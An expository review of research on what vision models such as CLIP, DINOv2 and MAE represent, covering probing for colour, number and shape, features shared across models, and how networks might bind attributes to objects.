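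By the definition above, the frog's cells don't track food, since they stay active when the food is gone and the little black thing remains. Representing a property is therefore different from tracking it. If a network learned to label cows using the grass channel, Shea's reasoning would suggest that the channel represents cows, though badly. Shea also offers a fallible test that supports the same conclusion. It picks out the correlation that would most improve performance if strengthened and most harm it if weakened. Strengthening the channel's correlation with cows would raise accuracy from 95% to 100%, while its correlation with grass is already perfect and can't be strengthened.

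What a channel tracks depends on what the network learned to do. A classifier trained on labels has to identify cows correctly as part of its task. MAE is trained to predict pixels correctly, and grass matters as much as cows for that, so there would be much less reason to say that the same channel in MAE is about cows. Even when the task is clear, the test may not settle what a channel tracks. Shea applies it to a small network that first recognises individual objects and then sorts them into two boxes. The sorting would improve equally if the middle layer correlated more closely with the individual object or with its category, so Shea has to choose between them by asking which better explains how the network works.

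Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, rejects the misrepresentation criterion because success and failure depend on how a system uses a representation as well as on whether the representation is right. The same map of Toronto leads a driver to the right place when used normally and reliably to the wrong place when held the wrong way round. A map that shows only the highways correctly will work for a driver who stays on them. Yetman asks instead that the information enable robust behaviour, which survives small changes in the circumstances, including changes that never actually occur. This requirement is closer to tracking, and it counts against the grass channel as a representation of cows, because recognition fails when the cow leaves the meadow. Yetman's conditions are meant to be sufficient together but may not all be necessary, so failing one doesn't settle whether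 the channel represents cows.

The tracking test changes the image to show what a vision channel responds to. The philosophical criteria concern whether a wrong response misrepresents the object or correctly represents something else, which depends on how the rest of the network uses that response. The experiments below mostly change the image, and few test how the network uses the channel's response.

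### The colour of a grey banana

Colour is a convenient test because an experimenter can remove it from a photograph while leaving the object recognisable. In *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026) asked whether a model's activations still contain an object's canonical colour (the colour things of its kind usually have) when the image is grey.

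Researchers collected pictures of 708 kinds of object, up to five of each, and assigned each kind one of ten colours. They converted the pictures to greyscale and evened out the brightness, since yellow things tend to be lighter than blue ones. They then trained linear probes on the averaged patch tokens of CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2, MAE and Swin-V2, a vision transformer that works at several scales. They tested the probes on kinds of object that were not in the training data. For example, a probe trained on lemons and daffodils had to predict "yellow" for a banana.

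The probes were right for 40% to 44% of the kinds at the best layer of each model. Always answering "white", the most common colour, would be right for 14%. Accuracy was 33 to 40 points higher on the original colour photographs, so most of a colour probe's usual success comes from visible colour.

To test whether the remaining signal is tied to the object, Chen and colleagues trained another probe to identify the object, then compared the colour probe's prediction with the canonical colour of the identified object. In the later layers of every model except MAE, the two colours matched in roughly 55% to 65% of cases. Two unrelated probes that predicted each colour as often as it occurs would match about 10% of the time. The match rate doesn't measure the colour probe's accuracy, because the object probe could be wrong. If the object probe classifies a grey lemon as a lime and the colour probe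 predicts green, that counts as a match.

The agreement is higher than the accuracy, which suggests that when an object is misidentified, the wrong colour is sometimes the usual colour of the object it was mistaken for. But both probes read the same vectors, and a furry texture could push one towards "bear" and the other towards "brown" without the model deriving the colour from the object. In some models, colour accuracy was also high in layers where object recognition was still improving. Colour and object identity are clearly related in these models, but the colour signal doesn't have to come from the identity.

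The best control used pairs of pictures from another collection, each showing an object once in its normal colour and once in an odd one, such as blue for a strawberry. After the pictures were converted to grey, a probe for the odd colour did about as well as always guessing the most common answer, while probes for the normal colour did better than that on both versions. This rules out the possibility that the probe was detecting traces of the visible colour that survived the conversion. It doesn't rule out texture, material or the arrangement of light and dark, which Chen and colleagues don't try to exclude because they regard them as part of how a model recognises an object.

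Red is the canonical colour of strawberries in general, but the blue strawberry isn't red, so canonical colour is not an object-level property in the sense used here. A feature that indicated "red" for the blue strawberry would be tracking the kind of object, which is a correlate of its colour. The grey images can't show whether these models make that mistake, because the blue is removed before the model receives the picture. They do show that a probe for "red" may combine two sources, the red in the picture and the usual redness of that kind of object, and that the two occur together in ordinary photographs.

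Chen and colleagues also asked three chatbots that accept images about the grey images. When asked for the colour of the object in the picture, which was always grey, Molmo was right 23% of the time, PaliGemma 17% and mPLUG-Owl 15%. When asked for the object's typical colour, PaliGemma was right only 4% of the time, although a probe on the activations inside its language model recovered that colour in 43% of cases. The form of PaliGemma's answers may explain part of this gap. Still, it is a good example of activations that meet the information criterion with little sign that the model uses the information.

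### CLIP and the colour of the background

In *Color in Visual-Language Models*, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) tested how well CLIP names visible colours. They used 440,000 synthetic images, each showing one plain shape on a plain background of a different colour. For each image, they gave CLIP eleven sentences of the form "The color of the object is …", each with a different colour word, and took the sentence CLIP scored as the best match to be its answer. They did the same for the background. White, grey and black count as achromatic, and the other colours as chromatic.

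| Shape | Background | Right about the shape | Right about the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromatic | Chromatic | 83.4% | 81.3% |
| Achromatic | Achromatic | 73.7% | 70.9% |
| Achromatic | Chromatic | 0.15% | 99.95% |
| Chromatic | Achromatic | 92.9% | 5.5% |

CLIP seems to match the text to whichever part of the image is colourful, and to follow the named part only when colourfulness doesn't distinguish the two. When the shape was grey, white or black and the background had a colour, CLIP gave the shape the background's colour in 99.83% of cases. The other rows rule out two alternative explanations, that CLIP reports the colour filling most of the image and that it can't separate a shape from its background. Asked about a grey background behind a coloured shape, CLIP gave the shape's colour 93% of the time, although the sentence included the word "background". When both parts were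 coloured, CLIP chose the shape's colour only 20% of the time if the text was a bare colour word, but 83% of the time if it was "The color of the object is …". The second row also shows that CLIP can use the word "grey" and its neighbours.

CLIP's answer for a grey shape fails both conditions of the definition. It doesn't change when the shape goes from grey to black, and it does change when the background goes from red to green. But the answer comes from comparing an image vector with a text vector, so either could be at fault. Captions seldom mention that something is grey, so CLIP's text encoder may have learned little about how the word is used. The image vector could still contain the shape's colour. That would be like Yetman's example of a driver who holds a good map the wrong way round. A probe on the image vector would help determine whether it contains the colour.

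Written words interfere even more. Arias and colleagues showed CLIP the names of colours printed in other colours on a white background, with sentences about the colour of the font. CLIP gave the font's colour 17% of the time and the named colour 81% of the time. On coloured backgrounds, it gave the font's colour only 2% of the time. They also found channels in CLIP, which they call colour multimodal neurons, that respond to a given colour as a background, as a font and as a written word. Such a channel may represent a single, coherent thing, roughly "red, in whatever form", but it does not track the colour of a surface, because the word "red" in blue ink also activates it.

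### Three fingers, three dots and the digit 3

Number is correlated with other properties of an image. Three dots cover more of the image than two, and a hand with three raised fingers has a different outline from a hand with two. Every collection of images has such correlates, but they differ between collections. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, used this difference to test 46 vision models. They call each collection a regime and used four for number: synthetic dots, photographed fingers, rendered spheres and handwritten digits.

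Their method finds the direction in which activations move when "two" becomes "three":

1. Within one regime, take 100 images of two and 100 images of three, and pair them so that the total distance between the paired vectors is as small as possible. The aim is that the images in a pair differ in little except number.
2. Subtract the vector for two from the vector for three in each pair, and average the differences. The average is the regime's direction.
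3. Measure the cosine between this direction and the individual differences, either held-out ones from the same regime or those from another regime.
4. Compare the result with the cosines for randomly chosen pairs of images.

Every model had a direction for two-to-three that beat chance within a regime, but the direction beat chance in only 46.9% of the tests between regimes. Sonthalia and colleagues call this pattern fragmented linearity. A supervised ViT failed in 8 of the 12 combinations of regimes, and a CLIP model failed in none.

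Shea's account of useful correlations requires a correlation to hold for a single reason, a condition that applies to this result. Suppose a certain shade of green indicates bacteria on meat and, by coincidence, a toxin in leaves. Someone who learned from meat to avoid that green would be right to avoid it in leaves too, but only by luck, because the correlation holds for a different reason in each case. The supervised ViT likewise seems to have learned "three" separately in each regime, and a researcher who tested a probe on fingers alone would see no sign of this.

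CLIP passed every test, but passing means only that the alignment beats chance. Its average cosine was between 0.51 and 0.74 within regimes and between 0.08 and 0.29 across them. Dividing a cross-regime value by the value within the regime being tested gives a rough estimate of the cosine between the two regimes' directions. For CLIP, this estimate is between about 0.15 and 0.41, where 1 would mean that all regimes share a single direction. SigLIP did better, with about 0.7 between dots and spheres.

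High agreement between dots and spheres is also the easiest kind to get without tracking number, since a third item fills more of the picture in both cases. MAE also shared directions between dots and spheres (0.30 and 0.34 before the division), but its sharing between these and fingers or digits did not beat chance, as one would expect if the direction tracked how much of the image is filled. Transfer between digits and fingers rules out that explanation, because the digit 3 does not consist of more objects than the digit 2.

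It is debatable whether a model should pass the test with digits. A feature that tracks the number of objects in a scene should have the same value, one, for a handwritten 3 and a handwritten 2. A direction shared by digits and fingers would be closer to the idea of three, which CLIP could have learned from captions, than to a count of objects. The failures therefore rule out a general direction for three in those models, but success with digits would be evidence for something other than an object-level property.

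Sonthalia and colleagues ran nine other changes through the same procedure, including these:

| Change | Regimes | Tests between regimes that beat chance |
|---|---|---|
| Dog to horse | Styles of picture | 99.3% |
| Young to old | Faces and hands | 94.6% |
| Clean to dirty | Carpets, kitchens, pools, rooms | 51.8% |
| Dry to wet | Various objects and scenes | 18.3% |

A transfer test rules out only the correlates that differ between regimes. Old faces and old hands both have wrinkles, so a direction for wrinkles would transfer as well as a direction for age. How to interpret the low transfer figures also depends partly on whether one expects a model to have a general representation of the property. A wet street shines and a wet dog has clumped fur, and a model could represent each accurately without representing wetness in general.

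For all ten changes, models with stronger directions within regimes also tended to have stronger agreement between regimes (rank correlations from 0.38 to 0.89). This is evidence against the idea that newer models merely learn each regime more thoroughly. Because the comparison only uses existing models, it doesn't show what causes the correlation.

### Shape against texture

The result for dogs and horses bears on an older dispute about whether vision models recognise objects by their shape or their surface texture. In photographs, the two go together. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues separated them with pictures such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Networks trained on ImageNet mostly went by texture, while people went by shape. Summarising this line of research in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) write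 that vision models rely more on texture than humans do.

Pictures whose shape and texture conflict show that a network's "cat" output doesn't track the object's shape, since the output changes when only the texture does. They don't rule out shape features inside the network, because the final label shows only which cue contributed more. If shape contributed 0.4 to the decision and texture 0.6, the label would match the texture every time, and someone who saw only the labels would think the network ignored shape.

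The dog and horse images were photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. A sketch of a horse has no coat, and its pencil lines look much like those in a sketch of a dog, so a direction for fur in photographs would be useless there. Yet the direction carried over in all but about four of 552 tests. So nearly all 46 models, including the supervised ones, represent something that photographed and sketched horses share, which can't be photographic texture and is likely outline. A model can represent shape in a way that survives a change of style and still rely on texture when the two conflict, so the two findings are compatible. As with number, beating chance doesn't mean that the direction is the same in every style.

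### What 162 models have in common

In all these cases, the researchers started from a property they had chosen. Mahner and colleagues instead looked for what different models share, then tried to identify it. If models mostly agreed on colours and textures, we might suspect that vision models track these and that "dog" and "wheel" are labels that people add.

They gave 162 models the same 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object. For each model they computed a matrix S of the similarities between all pairs of photographs, using the activations just before the output. They approximated it as

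S ≈ WWᵀ,

where W has a row for each photograph and 50 columns, and none of its entries are negative. Each column is a "dimension", which gives every photograph a score. A dimension of this kind is a pattern across photographs and not a direction in activation space, so one can compare it between models whose channels have nothing to do with each other. To measure how universal a dimension is, Mahner and colleagues matched it with its counterpart in each of the other models, averaged the squared cosines and corrected for chance.

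People then looked at the 64 highest-scoring photographs for each of 1,059 dimensions. They found no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, but in only 4% at the universal end. There, 80% of the dimensions grouped photographs by a shared object or concept, with or without a shared appearance. A measure that needs no human judgement gave the same picture. For each dimension, they calculated

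η² = (variation between kinds of object) / (total variation).

A dimension would get 1 if all 12 photographs of each kind had the same score on it, because all the variation would then be between kinds. In the most universal tenth of the dimensions, about 78% of the variation was between kinds, while in the least universal tenth, about 71% was among photographs of the same kind, which differed in things like colour, texture and viewpoint.

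Architecture, size, accuracy and the amount of training data made no reliable difference to how universal a model's dimensions were. Models with more universal dimensions were better at predicting the activity of cells in the visual cortex of macaques (a correlation of 0.74) and which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out. Within each model, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted 42% of those choices and the other half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing.

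This rules out that models agree mainly on colours, textures and other surface appearances. It doesn't show that the dimensions track properties of the objects, because nobody changed the correlates. Twelve photographs of cows will have similar scores on a dimension for grass, so η² would be high for that dimension too. Mahner and colleagues repeated the analysis on photographs of objects in cluttered rooms and from unusual angles, and the ranking of the models stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.81). That makes the universality scores more trustworthy but doesn't show what each dimension tracks. The shared dimensions are also only part of what a model represents, since removing a universal dimension damaged the reconstruction of a model's similarities about as much as removing an idiosyncratic one.

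A high η² also has a drawback, because a dimension that gives every cow the same score carries no information about a particular cow's position, apparent size or orientation, which are also object-level properties. Hong and colleagues found in 2016 that an object's position, size and pose became easier to read in deeper layers, even though categories also become clearer there. This rules out the simple picture in which a network identifies a cow by discarding all other information about the animal. The finding concerns what a probe can read, so it meets the information criterion but doesn't establish whether the network uses this information.

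## Why a list of features can lose the objects

Even if every feature tracked a property of objects, a drawing of a red square and a blue circle (image A) would produce the same list of active features as a drawing of a blue square and a red circle (image B). A stricter version of this argument shows which assumptions cause the problem, and so which ones a network could violate to avoid it.

### Two scenes, one code

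The argument has three premises:

1. An attribute contributes the same vector whichever object has it.
2. The contributions add up.
3. Nothing else contributes. In particular, no feature stands for a combination of attributes or for a place in the image.

If each attribute has its own channel, in the order red, blue, square, circle, then red is (1, 0, 0, 0) and square is (0, 0, 1, 0). A red square is therefore (1, 0, 1, 0).

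| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Left object | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| Right object | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| Sum | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |

For any four attribute vectors r, b, s and c, image A gives (r + s) + (b + c) and image B gives (b + s) + (r + c), which are the same four terms in a different order. This is true whether or not the vectors are perpendicular, and in any number of dimensions. Later processing can't distinguish the images from this sum, because any function, including the most flexible probe, gives the same output for the same input.

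*On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) calls this the "superposition catastrophe" and traces a simple form of it to Rosenblatt in 1961. "Superposition" here means adding the codes of several objects, not storing more features than there are channels. The problem occurs even in the four-channel code, which has no overlapping directions.

A single object causes no ambiguity, and *Binding via Reconstruction Clustering* (2015) points out that many popular datasets avoid the problem by showing one object per image. Two objects of the same colour are also unambiguous. A red square and a red circle add up to (2, 0, 1, 1), and no other pair of objects gives that sum. But with n objects that all differ in colour and shape, there are n! ways to pair the colours with the shapes: 6 for three objects and 720 for six.

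Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measure the ambiguity in bits. A list of the objects in a scene determines the list of attributes present, but not the other way round. With 8 colours and 8 shapes, there are 16 possible attributes and 64 possible objects. Their test images each contain 18 different objects made from 6 of the colours and 6 of the shapes. Specifying the objects takes 39.9 bits on average, and the attribute list supplies only 7.0. The remaining 32.9 bits correspond to about 8 billion sets of objects that share each attribute list. Summing the attributes over all objects would also record how many are red, which narrows the possibilities. But if each of the six colours and six shapes occurs three times, 297,200 sets of objects still have the same counts.

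Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, proves a version of the argument for models like CLIP, which compare one image vector i with one caption vector t. Take a caption such as "a red car and a blue dog", and swap the colours to get a false one. The binding margin is

M = i · (t_correct − t_swapped),

and the model prefers the right caption only if M is positive. If the caption vector depends only on which words occur, the two caption vectors are equal and M is zero, for every image encoder and any number of dimensions. The same reasoning works for images. If the image vector depends only on which attributes are present, images A and B have the same vector, so the model prefers the same caption for both and is wrong about at least one.

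These statements depend on their "if" conditions. Lo also shows that some set of vectors gives every scene's own caption the highest score, and that scenes of k objects need as few as 2k dimensions. A theorem therefore can't show that such models are unable to bind unless it adds a condition, which one can check. Training might still fail to find the vectors. *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks* (2021) similarly attributes the binding problem to how a particular system represents things, not to vision itself. The swap argument applies to any description that only lists attributes, but whether a given network's activations satisfy the three premises must be tested empirically.

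### Mix-ups in human vision

People sometimes make the errors one would expect from a list of attributes. The psychologist Anne Treisman proposed that we register colours and shapes separately across the whole visual field, and must focus on one place at a time to combine them correctly. If so, when attention is overloaded, we should sometimes see the right attributes in the wrong combinations. Treisman called these errors illusory conjunctions.

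In an experiment that Treisman and Schmidt published in 1982, people briefly saw three coloured letters with black digits on either side. They had to identify the digits first and then report the letters, and they often combined the colour of one letter with the identity of another. Under this load, such errors outnumbered reports of attributes that weren't in the display. But *Illusory conjunctions* points out that the conditions with and without load also differed in display time, uncertainty about position and how soon people answered. *Demystifying visual awareness* suggests that the task was too complex, and notes that the experimenters adjusted the display time to set the difficulty. People make no errors when the task is too easy and guess when it is too hard, while in between they make the most obvious errors, which include wrong combinations. The experiment is therefore better evidence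 that people can register attributes without pairing them than that a lack of attention causes them to do so.

Researchers also disagree about whether the premises hold for the brain. Roelfsema and Serre hold that perceiving coherent objects generally requires binding across separate maps for different attributes. Scholte and de Haan (2026), in *Beyond binding*, reply that populations of neurons in the brain overlap and respond to mixtures of attributes, so many combinations are available without a separate binding step. The colours, textures and curves of a hand or a face occur together so regularly that their combination is easy to read off. On this view, explicit binding is necessary only when such regularities are absent or when the task requires judging a relation. The coloured shapes lack such regularities, since a square is no more likely to be red than any other shape is.

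### Ways to keep the pairing

The most direct remedy is to add features for combinations of attributes. With one extra channel for "red square", image A becomes (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and image B becomes (1, 1, 1, 1, 0). One channel is enough to distinguish these two images, but 8 colours and 8 shapes have 64 combinations. With three attributes of 8 values each, there are 512 combinations but only 24 individual values. With five such attributes, there are 32,768 combinations and 40 values. A network is unlikely to have a channel for every combination, though it could have channels for the common ones.

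Another remedy is to keep a separate list for each place. The rows for the left and right objects in the table above already differ between the images. Convolutional networks and vision transformers both start with one vector per position. The pairing disappears when the network averages over positions, because both images then give (½, ½, ½, ½).

A network can rescue the pairing if it computes a combination *before* averaging. Suppose a layer applies

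max(0, red + square − 1)

at each position. In image A, this gives 1 on the left and 0 on the right, so the average is ½. In image B, it gives 0 in both places. A summary vector can therefore contain information about the pairing even though it has no positions, provided that an earlier layer combined the attributes where they occurred together.

A separate list for each patch only approximates a separate list for each object. If a red ring surrounds a small blue square inside a single patch, that patch's list contains both colours and both shapes, and it is again unclear which colour belongs to which shape. A large object covers many patches, and nothing in their lists shows that they belong together. Some systems avoid these problems by separating the objects first. *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2022) describes pipelines in which one network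 proposes a region for each object and a second network extracts the attributes of one region at a time. This keeps the codes of different objects from being added together, but the system needs more weights.

The attributes of an object can also be multiplied instead of added. Let red be (1, 0) and blue (0, 1) among colours, and let square be (1, 0) and circle (0, 1) among shapes. The product of a colour vector and a shape vector is a table with every entry of the first multiplied by every entry of the second. Adding the tables for the two objects gives:

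| | Square, image A | Circle, image A | Square, image B | Circle, image B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The totals for red, blue, square and circle are still all 1 in both images, but the tables differ. Multiplying a table by the vector for red picks out its top row, which gives the shape of the red object. The result is (1, 0), or square, for image A and (0, 1), or circle, for image B.

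In this example, the product is just a grid of combination features. The method is more useful when each attribute is a pattern over many channels, because the same rule then produces a code for any colour with any shape, including pairs the network has never encountered. However, the codes are large, since the product of two vectors of 768 numbers has 589,824 numbers.

A family of methods called vector symbolic architectures includes ways to shrink the product. In *Optimal quadratic binding for relational reasoning in vector symbolic neural architectures*, Hiratani and Sompolinsky (2022) describe the general method, which is to bind the two vectors of each pair with some operation and then add up the results. One well-known operation, the holographic reduced representation, compresses the product to the length of a single vector but adds noise. With it, the error in recovering one member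 of a pair from the other was ½, on a scale where an answer of all zeros would score 1. The best operation they found reduced the error to ⅕.

Plain addition has no error for a single pair. If red is known, subtracting it from red + square gives exactly square. With two objects, subtracting red from (1, 1, 1, 1) leaves (0, 1, 1, 1), which is blue, square and circle, and this doesn't show which shape was red.

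Products also work less well as scenes get more crowded. Swapping two attributes changes two of the k terms in the sum, so if the terms don't overlap, the cosine similarity between the original and swapped codes is 1 − 2/k. That is 0 for two objects and 0.8 for ten. Lo shows that nesting shrinks the difference faster. If each part of a scene consists of b smaller parts, through D levels, an idealised code of this type changes by only 2/bᴰ when two of the smallest parts are swapped. In Lo's simulations with vectors of 512 numbers and b = 2, the change was reliably detectable only down to the second level. This limit applies to codes built by repeated binding and adding, not to every possible encoder.

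It is also possible to keep addition and drop the premise that an attribute always contributes the same vector. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, review a method that represents an ordered pair of vectors x and y as

r = Ax + By,

where A and B are two different fixed matrices. Let x be the code of the left object and y the code of the right one. For a very simple choice, let A leave a vector unchanged and B double it. Image A then becomes (1, 2, 1, 2) and image B becomes (2, 1, 1, 2). Entries with the same number belong to the same object, so image A has red with square and image B has blue with square.

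Doubling would fail in practice, because a strongly red object on the left would look like an ordinary red object on the right. Wattenberg and Viégas therefore consider matrices that rotate vectors in different random ways. "Red on the left" and "red on the right" then have nearly perpendicular directions, so one can read them separately. Each additional object needs another matrix and another full set of directions, which increases the interference between readings. The method is plausible for transformers because an attention layer similarly multiplies vectors from other tokens by a matrix and adds them to the current token.

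### Does a combination have parts?

The choice between these methods bears on an older dispute about neural networks as models of the mind. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, compared networks with classical computers, which store expressions that have parts. The expression "A&B" contains the expression "A", and a rule that turns any "P&Q" into "P" works on it because of its form. In a network, a node labelled "A&B" may activate a node labelled "A", but it doesn't contain that node. Only the label has parts, and the network would run the same way under any other labels. Similarly, the word "red" in the name of a dictionary entry called "red square" is no evidence that the entry shares anything with the entry called "red".

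Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument is that some mental abilities come in families, a property they call systematicity. Anyone who can think that the square is red and the circle is blue can also think that the square is blue and the circle is red. Structured expressions explain this easily, since both thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement. Dedicated combination features don't explain it, because a network could have a channel for red squares and none for blue squares. Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network could implement a classical system. McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, states the resulting challenge as a dilemma: a network theory that can't explain systematicity is inadequate, and one that explains it by implementing structured expressions isn't an alternative to them.

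Smolensky's product method, published in 1990, was one of many replies to the challenge. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) reviews these replies and finds it generally unclear whether they meet it. Some evidence suggests that products help with the empirical side of the challenge. *Systematicity* reports that two widely used kinds of network generalised less than people did, and that networks based on such products overcame this limitation.

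The main question is whether a product has parts in the relevant sense. The table for a red square doesn't contain the vector for red the way "A&B" contains "A", but a multiplication recovers it. If being recoverable is enough to make the vector a part, the network has implemented a classical structure, and if it isn't, the network provides a new explanation of systematicity. The answer doesn't matter for reading a vision model, because the two drawings have different codes either way.

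### What a dictionary would find

What a sparse autoencoder finds depends on how the network composes its features, and even plain addition can produce misleading entries. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes dictionaries that learn "red triangle" in place of "red" and "triangle", which reduces the number of active entries, as feature absorption does. Even if a network only adds attributes, a dictionary trained on it could have an entry for each of the four combinations in the drawings. "Red square" plus "blue circle" would then reconstruct the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) perfectly, and so would "blue square" plus "red circle". The encoder receives the same vector for both images, so it has to activate the same entries for both. Combination entries are therefore not evidence that the network records the combinations.

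Matrix binding would produce duplicate features. Wattenberg and Viégas consider a network with m features that stores pairs as x + Ay, where A is a matrix. A dictionary trained on its activations would probably find 2m directions, since each feature v has a counterpart Av, which they call an "echo" feature. The drawings would include one entry for red in the first object and another for red in the second. Both would have red things among their top images, so a researcher could easily take them for a redundant pair or for two shades of red. They might also affect the output differently, which matters for steering.

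Fel, Wang and colleagues found "Elsewhere" entries in DINOv2 that are active around a rabbit but not on it. A speculative explanation is that attention might copy "rabbit" into other tokens through a matrix. One way to check is to look, as Wattenberg and Viégas suggest, for a single linear transformation that maps many entries onto their apparent duplicates. If one matrix mapped the ordinary animal entries onto the "Elsewhere" entries, that would be strong evidence for echoes.

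With products, the number of possible features grows from m to m², so a thousand features would have a million ordered pairs. Many of these would be too rare in the training images for a dictionary to learn, even if the network represents them. Wattenberg and Viégas call such undiscovered information "dark matter". They describe their arguments as conjectural, and the evidence that trained networks use products is mixed. One study found signs of products in recurrent networks, while another looked for such mechanisms in CLIP and got largely negative results.

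A dictionary might miss some relational information however many images it was trained on. Feng and Steinhardt reported in 2023 that language models seem to connect related tokens with matching tags. A hypothetical vision model could do this with a single number, +1 for every patch of one object and −1 for every patch of another, with the two values assigned at random in each image. A dictionary might find the tag's direction, but the top images for it would have nothing in common, because +1 would mean a dog in one image and a chair in the next. A probe on a single token couldn't learn anything from the tag either. The information is in the comparison between tokens, since the product of two tags is 1 if the patches belong to the same object and −1 if they don't. Wattenberg and Viégas propose training dictionaries on the differences between tokens. In this example, the tags of two patches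 differ by 0 within an object and by 2 or −2 between objects, so a dictionary of differences could have entries for the boundaries between objects.

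## What trained models record about which attributes belong together

CLIP often behaves as if it stored only a list of attributes. *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested it on images of two objects. For each image, CLIP had to choose between two captions, such as "an orange square and a blue triangle" and the same caption with the colours swapped. It chose correctly 56% of the time on CLEVR, a set of rendered scenes with cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours. On PUG:SPARE, which has rendered animals in unnatural colours, it was right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. These errors could come from the image vector, the caption vector or the comparison between them.

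### Reading the pairing from one vector

To find out which, Koishigarina and colleagues trained linear probes on the image vectors alone, one for each kind of object. The cube probe had to predict the cube's colour. If the cube and the sphere swap colours, the correct answer changes even though the list of attributes stays the same. The probes were right for 96% of new CLEVR scenes and 95% of new PUG:SPARE scenes. Probes on the caption vectors were almost perfect.

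The study compares these results with guessing among eight colours, which gives 12%, but a fairer baseline is about 56%. Someone who knows the two colours in a picture, but not which object has which, is right half the time when the colours differ and always when they match, which happens in one CLEVR scene out of eight. The probes also score far above 56%, so CLIP's image vector contains more than a list of colours.

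Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders from scratch to identify only which colours were present. Probes for the colour of a particular object reached 66% on the resulting image vectors and 85% on the caption vectors. Both figures are above 56%, which suggests a network can retain some information about pairing even if its training never rewards it.

In another test, linear classifiers used CLIP's image vectors to judge whether a scene full of green spheres and red cubes also contained a single red sphere. They were right more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects in the scene, while classifiers on an untrained CLIP stayed at chance. The red sphere adds no new colour or shape, so the vectors must hold more than a list of the attributes present. But they might only record how much of each attribute there is, not which attributes belong together. Without the red sphere, the scene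 has as many red objects as cubes, and with it there is one more red object. A classifier could detect the red sphere by subtracting the amount of "cube" from the amount of "red". The colour probes are therefore better evidence of binding.

If the image and caption vectors both contain the pairing, the comparison between them must be losing it. Koishigarina and colleagues replaced the usual dot product, i · t, with i · (At), where A is a matrix trained on correct and swapped captions, and left both encoders unchanged. Accuracy on new scenes rose from 58% to 95% on CLEVR and from 50% to 94% on PUG:SPARE. The two encoders seem to store pairings along different directions, which the matrix aligns. On real photographs paired with word-swapped captions, a matrix trained on COCO raised accuracy from 62% to 74%, but it also lowered CLIP's accuracy at naming ImageNet objects from 56% to 46%.

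The high scores come from test scenes that combined two objects in new ways, but each object had already appeared in the training data for the probes and the matrix. A scene might be the first to show a brown cube with a red cylinder, for example, but not the first to show a brown cube. On an older set of scenes that keeps some coloured shapes out of training altogether, the repaired CLIP was right only 1.29% of the time. That is probably well below chance, as one would expect if the matrix were biased towards the colour-shape pairs in its training data.

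### Scenes as sums of objects

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, looked for the form in which the image vector stores the pairing. They estimated a vector for each object, such as "red lion", by averaging the image vectors of all scenes that contain it. They then tested whether a scene with objects o₁ and o₂ has approximately the vector

f(scene) ≈ u(o₁) + u(o₂).

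On PUG:SPARE, such sums accounted for 75% of the variance in CLIP's image vectors, or 84% when each object had a separate vector for each position. The figures for DINOv2 were 78% and 86%. For CLIP, the position-specific sum was closer to the correct scene's vector than to any other scene's in 93% of cases.

The swap argument does not apply to such a sum if each object's vector differs from the sum of its attribute vectors. A red lion and a blue zebra then give a different total from a blue lion and a red zebra, and a linear probe can detect the difference.

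To check that object vectors contain more than their attributes, Uselis and colleagues estimated a vector for each attribute in the same way. They subtracted the vectors for red, lion, blue and zebra from the scene's vector and trained new probes on the remainder. In the table, an answer about attributes or objects counts as correct only if everything present in the scene scores higher than everything absent.

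| | CLIP: attributes | CLIP: objects | Untrained: attributes | Untrained: objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing subtracted | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Attribute vectors subtracted | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| Object vectors subtracted | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

After the subtraction, a probe can hardly tell which colours and animals are present, but it can still usually identify the coloured animals. In a separate set of results for PUG:SPARE, CLIP's object scores are lower, at 0.88 before the subtraction and 0.73 after. DINOv2 shows the same pattern, with object scores of 0.79 before and 0.62 after.

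As a control, Uselis and colleagues subtracted the vectors of unrelated objects, and CLIP's object score stayed at 0.92. However, they chose each unrelated vector by a fixed rule based on the object present, so the subtraction itself adds information about that object's identity. This probably explains why the same control raised the untrained network's object score from 0.71 to 0.88.

Scene vectors can also be edited by subtracting the vector for one object and adding the vector for another. When the two objects in a CLEVR scene differed in both colour and shape, the edited vector's nearest neighbour was the intended scene in practically every case. When they shared an attribute, as a red cube and a red sphere do, the success rate fell to 38%. Uselis and colleagues suggest that the overlap makes it hard to remove one object without affecting the other. But if scene vectors were exact sums,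 subtracting one object's vector would leave the other's intact however much they overlapped. So either the sum or the estimated object vectors must be less accurate for these scenes, where binding is difficult.

### What an untrained network provides

The untrained network's results affect how much one can conclude from CLIP's. A probe given only a perfect list of attributes could reach an object score of at most 0.5 on PUG:SPARE, because each list fits two equally common pairings and the probe has to give the same answer for both. A network with random weights scored 0.71, and subtracting the attribute vectors lowered its score by only 5 points.

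Random weights can do this because a nonlinear layer that mixes colour and outline where they occur together produces some responses to the combination even without training, and a probe can pick out the useful ones. Finding object information after the subtraction therefore does not show that a network has learned it. Training seems to account for the difference in accuracy between the two networks, which is 25 points in the table and 17 in the separate results for PUG:SPARE.

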